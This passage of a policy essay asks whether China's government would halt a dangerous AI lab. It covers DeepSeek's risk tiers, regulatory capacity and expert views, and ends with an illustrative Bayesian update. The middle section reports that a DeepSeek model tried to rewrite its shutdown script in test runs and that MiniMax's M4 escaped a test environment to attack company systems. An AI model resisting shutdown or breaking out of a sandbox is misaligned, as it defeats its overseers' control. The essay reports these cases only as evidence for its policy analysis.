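Some Chinese labs are behind schedule, but for other reasons. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) attributes the expected delay of the two labs' next models to a shortage of advanced chips and to American safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

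The new limits on releasing models appear to come from the companies themselves. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones on all four and place it at one of three levels.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for open release |
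|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence of an adequate safety margin, as well as the committee's approval |

Testers must examine a model without the filters that protect DeepSeek's online service, which is sensible because those filters are not included with the parameters. But the levels are relative, so a model with dangerous abilities would count as L1 if another company had already released a more dangerous one. The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and it decides whether to release a model after the company has finished training it.

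DeepSeek's policy followed an outside test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, by about a week. In that test, one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). MiniMax reported that its new M4 model could chain software flaws together to escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company withheld some capabilities from the public version. Ma Jingjing's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted a Beijing academic who called such limits "self-initiated".

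Both findings are warnings that might lead a government to intervene, but the only known response came from the companies. Officials may have acted in private, as the CAC seems to have done when it advised Didi to postpone its listing. A lab that received such advice about a training run would have little reason to publicise it. The lack of public reports is therefore evidence against frequent or drastic orders, but it does not rule out a private one.

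Companies disclose little about their testing either. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and nine of those had one by launch day. The companies may have tested others privately, but if regulators were demanding tests for dangerous capabilities, one would expect more evidence of them.

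### From platforms to AI labs

The argument that the crackdown tells us how China would treat a dangerous AI lab needs three premises.

1. The government disciplined companies it valued, at a real cost to itself.
2. A frontier AI lab resembles those companies in the ways that mattered.
3. The government would act on the particular danger, and soon enough to prevent it.

The first premise holds in part. China's leaders persisted for months while shareholders in national champions took heavy losses, but because of the selection problem, they may have been punishing businesses they already valued less. They also eased off when the economy weakened. The crackdown therefore supports only the narrower claim that a state will hurt successful companies for a year or two while its economy is strong enough.

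### How far an AI lab resembles Alibaba

Some platform companies also develop AI. Alibaba makes Qwen, ByteDance makes Doubao, and both have already obeyed the CAC on other matters. The regulators that disciplined platforms have at least as much power over AI, because they control which models may reach Chinese users and what data they may use. The state also has the same power over founders and senior engineers, because most of them live in China and it can stop them from leaving.

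Some labs may be easier to restrain than Ant was because they need money. Ant was profitable and survived without a listing, but a lab that spends more than it earns could not wait six years for permission to sell shares. Rong reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to RMB100 billion and that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Officials at the summer meetings also raised the idea of restricting who may fund AI start-ups, according to The Straits Times' source, which would give them another way to restrain the labs.

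The tools used against platforms work less well on AI models. When the CAC removed Didi's apps, the company lost new customers every day until it complied. Removing a chatbot from the app stores would not stop its developer from training the next model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. To prevent a dangerous release, officials would need to know about the model beforehand and have authority over the data centre or the training run. The 2023 registration rules don't give them that authority.

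Complaints also helped build the cases against platforms. Merchants and competitors had complained about Alibaba for years, and SAMR took evidence from them. A model still in training has no customers to complain about it, so officials depend on the lab's own reports or a whistle-blower.

The Chinese government also gives AI a higher priority than it ever gave online shopping or ride-hailing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a key engine of growth. That October, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the article promises support for AI research, data and computing power, as well as better risk monitoring and safety oversight. Officials who restrained a leading lab would be pursuing the article's safety aims at the expense of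 its development aims.

Rivalry with the United States adds to the pressure against a halt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the October draft among China's efforts to limit transfers of tools it sees as vital to that competition. In September the minister of state security warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 has said China needs its own version of Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. Officials who think this way see a foreign model's dangerous abilities as a reason to build a similar one, so understanding the danger better may make them less willing to stop. Rivalry could also favour restraint if each government believed the other would stop too. The two countries have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but Chinese state media have dismissed American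 executives' calls for a slowdown as self-interested.

The evidence for the second premise is therefore strong that the state has power over a lab, but weak that it is willing to use that power. The nearest precedent for how the state treats strategic work inside a large company is SAMR's order to Alibaba, which did not restrict the company's cloud computing or chip design.

### Whether officials would act on this danger

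Chinese officials have publicly acknowledged that AI might escape human control. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

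Warnings at this level have come before any AI disaster, which puts AI ahead of online lending at a comparable stage. But officials also knew about exclusive dealing for years before SAMR opened a case. China's leaders moved against the platforms only once they saw a threat to financial stability, national security or their own authority.

A model that escaped its developer's control would threaten all three, so the government would probably act very quickly after a serious, visible incident. Its agencies have already responded fairly quickly to one visible risk. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, several of them issued warnings, set up standards and assessed the platforms that hosted it, according to *AI Safety in China*.

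Prevention is harder, because a frontier model's most dangerous abilities may cause no complaints until someone uses them. The information lag that Angela Huyue Zhang described for platforms could be longer for a lab, since outsiders cannot observe a model before its release. The lag could also matter more, because regulators made up for some of their delay with Alibaba by making it drop its exclusive contracts after five years, but they could not undo the release of a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

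Even well-informed officials may lack the authority to act on what they know. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to act and those with the power often cannot evaluate a frontier model. The PBoC did not have this problem with Ant, because it understood lending and could also write the rules for it.

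The testing bodies are improving. *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-backed institution has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, announced in July 2026, that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Neither benchmark would stop a training run unless an agency had decided in advance which results would require it to act.

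### What China and AI researchers expect

Optimists stress that the state already has the tools to regulate AI developers. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government could use them to require frontier safety policies, in which a company commits to testing for dangerous capabilities and to adopting safeguards if it finds them. Such policies would fit the Party's stated goals. The post criticizes leading Chinese companies for not having published any, but DeepSeek has since done so.

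Concordia AI's newsletter describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, that proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models when a catastrophic risk appears. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC's views. The proposal is the nearest thing to official interest in a training halt, but it concerns international cooperation and gives no Chinese agency a duty to act.

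At a roundtable in May 2026, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, Chinese legal experts proposed requiring a filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or limited to domestic use.

Sceptics doubt that a regulator under the Party could enforce such rules against the Party's own priorities. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an independent AI regulator is unrealistic in a one-party state, because powerful officials and the companies they support do not want anyone monitoring or criticising them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere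 was also patchy.

In a 2024 talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Angela Huyue Zhang applied her "dynamic pyramid" model to AI. The university's announcement describes regulators balancing innovation, control and geopolitical competition. Her work supports the prediction that, if AI follows the pattern of the platforms, officials will tolerate risks for years and then intervene suddenly and too broadly. That would eventually restrain the labs, but perhaps only after the first serious accident.

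The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. The crackdown showed that Chinese regulators can discipline a powerful company without being independent of the country's political leaders, as long as those leaders want it disciplined. Independence matters when the leaders would rather let the company continue, which may well be the usual case with a leading AI lab.

### An illustrative update

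Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can show how much the crackdown should change a reader's mind about whether the Chinese government is willing to restrain a strategic AI lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader starts at 50%. Suppose also that a willing government would have had a 90% chance of carrying out something like the crackdown, and an unwilling one a 60% chance, because it could punish shopping and taxi companies while protecting the technologies it valued more. The crackdown should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 60%.

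The revised probability that the government is willing is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%. The evidence favours willingness by only 1.5 to 1 because a willing government and an unwilling one would both probably have done the same thing.

| Starting probability | Crackdown if willing | Crackdown if unwilling | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
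| 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 53% |

The third column matters most, and the figure a reader chooses for it depends on the selection problem. A reader who thinks China's leaders still prized Alibaba in 2020 would choose something like 20% and learn a great deal from the crackdown, while one who thinks they had already written off consumer apps would choose 80% and learn almost nothing.

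The Ant, Alibaba and Didi cases should count as one update, because they were parts of one campaign and came from the same change in the leaders' priorities. Counting them as three separate updates of 1.5 to 1 would wrongly raise even odds to 77%. The Manus order adds little, because a government that wanted to protect its AI industry no matter what would also have kept a promising company out of American ownership.

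The lack of a known safety order slightly lowers the estimated probability that the government is willing to issue one. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a willing government would have issued an order by now and the public would have heard about it, compared with 2% for an unwilling government. The lack of a known order then lowers the estimate from 60% to about 57%. The change is small because even a willing government might not yet have seen a model it considered dangerous enough.

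A timely halt also requires more than willingness. If there is a 57% chance that the government is willing, and a 50% chance that a willing government would learn of a dangerous model before its release, the chance of a timely halt is about 28%. Testing and reporting rules are therefore more relevant than Alibaba's history to the risk that a model causes harm before anyone notices.

### The power to direct a lab

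A government that can halt a lab can also tell it what to build and who may use the result. Chinese officials reportedly used the freeze on game licences to ask for changes that had nothing to do with children's playing time. An agency that must approve a model's release could likewise ask the lab for early access, or for changes that suit the state.

MiniMax will provide M4's restricted capabilities to a limited group of approved research institutions in China. This keeps them away from criminals, and may be the right decision for a model that can break into computer systems. It also means that China's party-state could direct how the capabilities are used. There is no evidence that officials asked MiniMax to restrict access this way, but the roundtable's proposal to limit the most sensitive models to domestic use would make similar arrangements policy.

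A halt would protect the public only if the officials who ordered it wanted nobody to have the capability. If they wanted it for themselves, they could stop a public release for good safety reasons and let the work continue in private. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart, especially if the agency kept its reasons secret, as the CAC did with its national-security findings on Didi. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court after refusing to let the armed forces use its model without limits, but a Chinese lab that refused a similar demand would have to bring its case before judges whom the Party directs.
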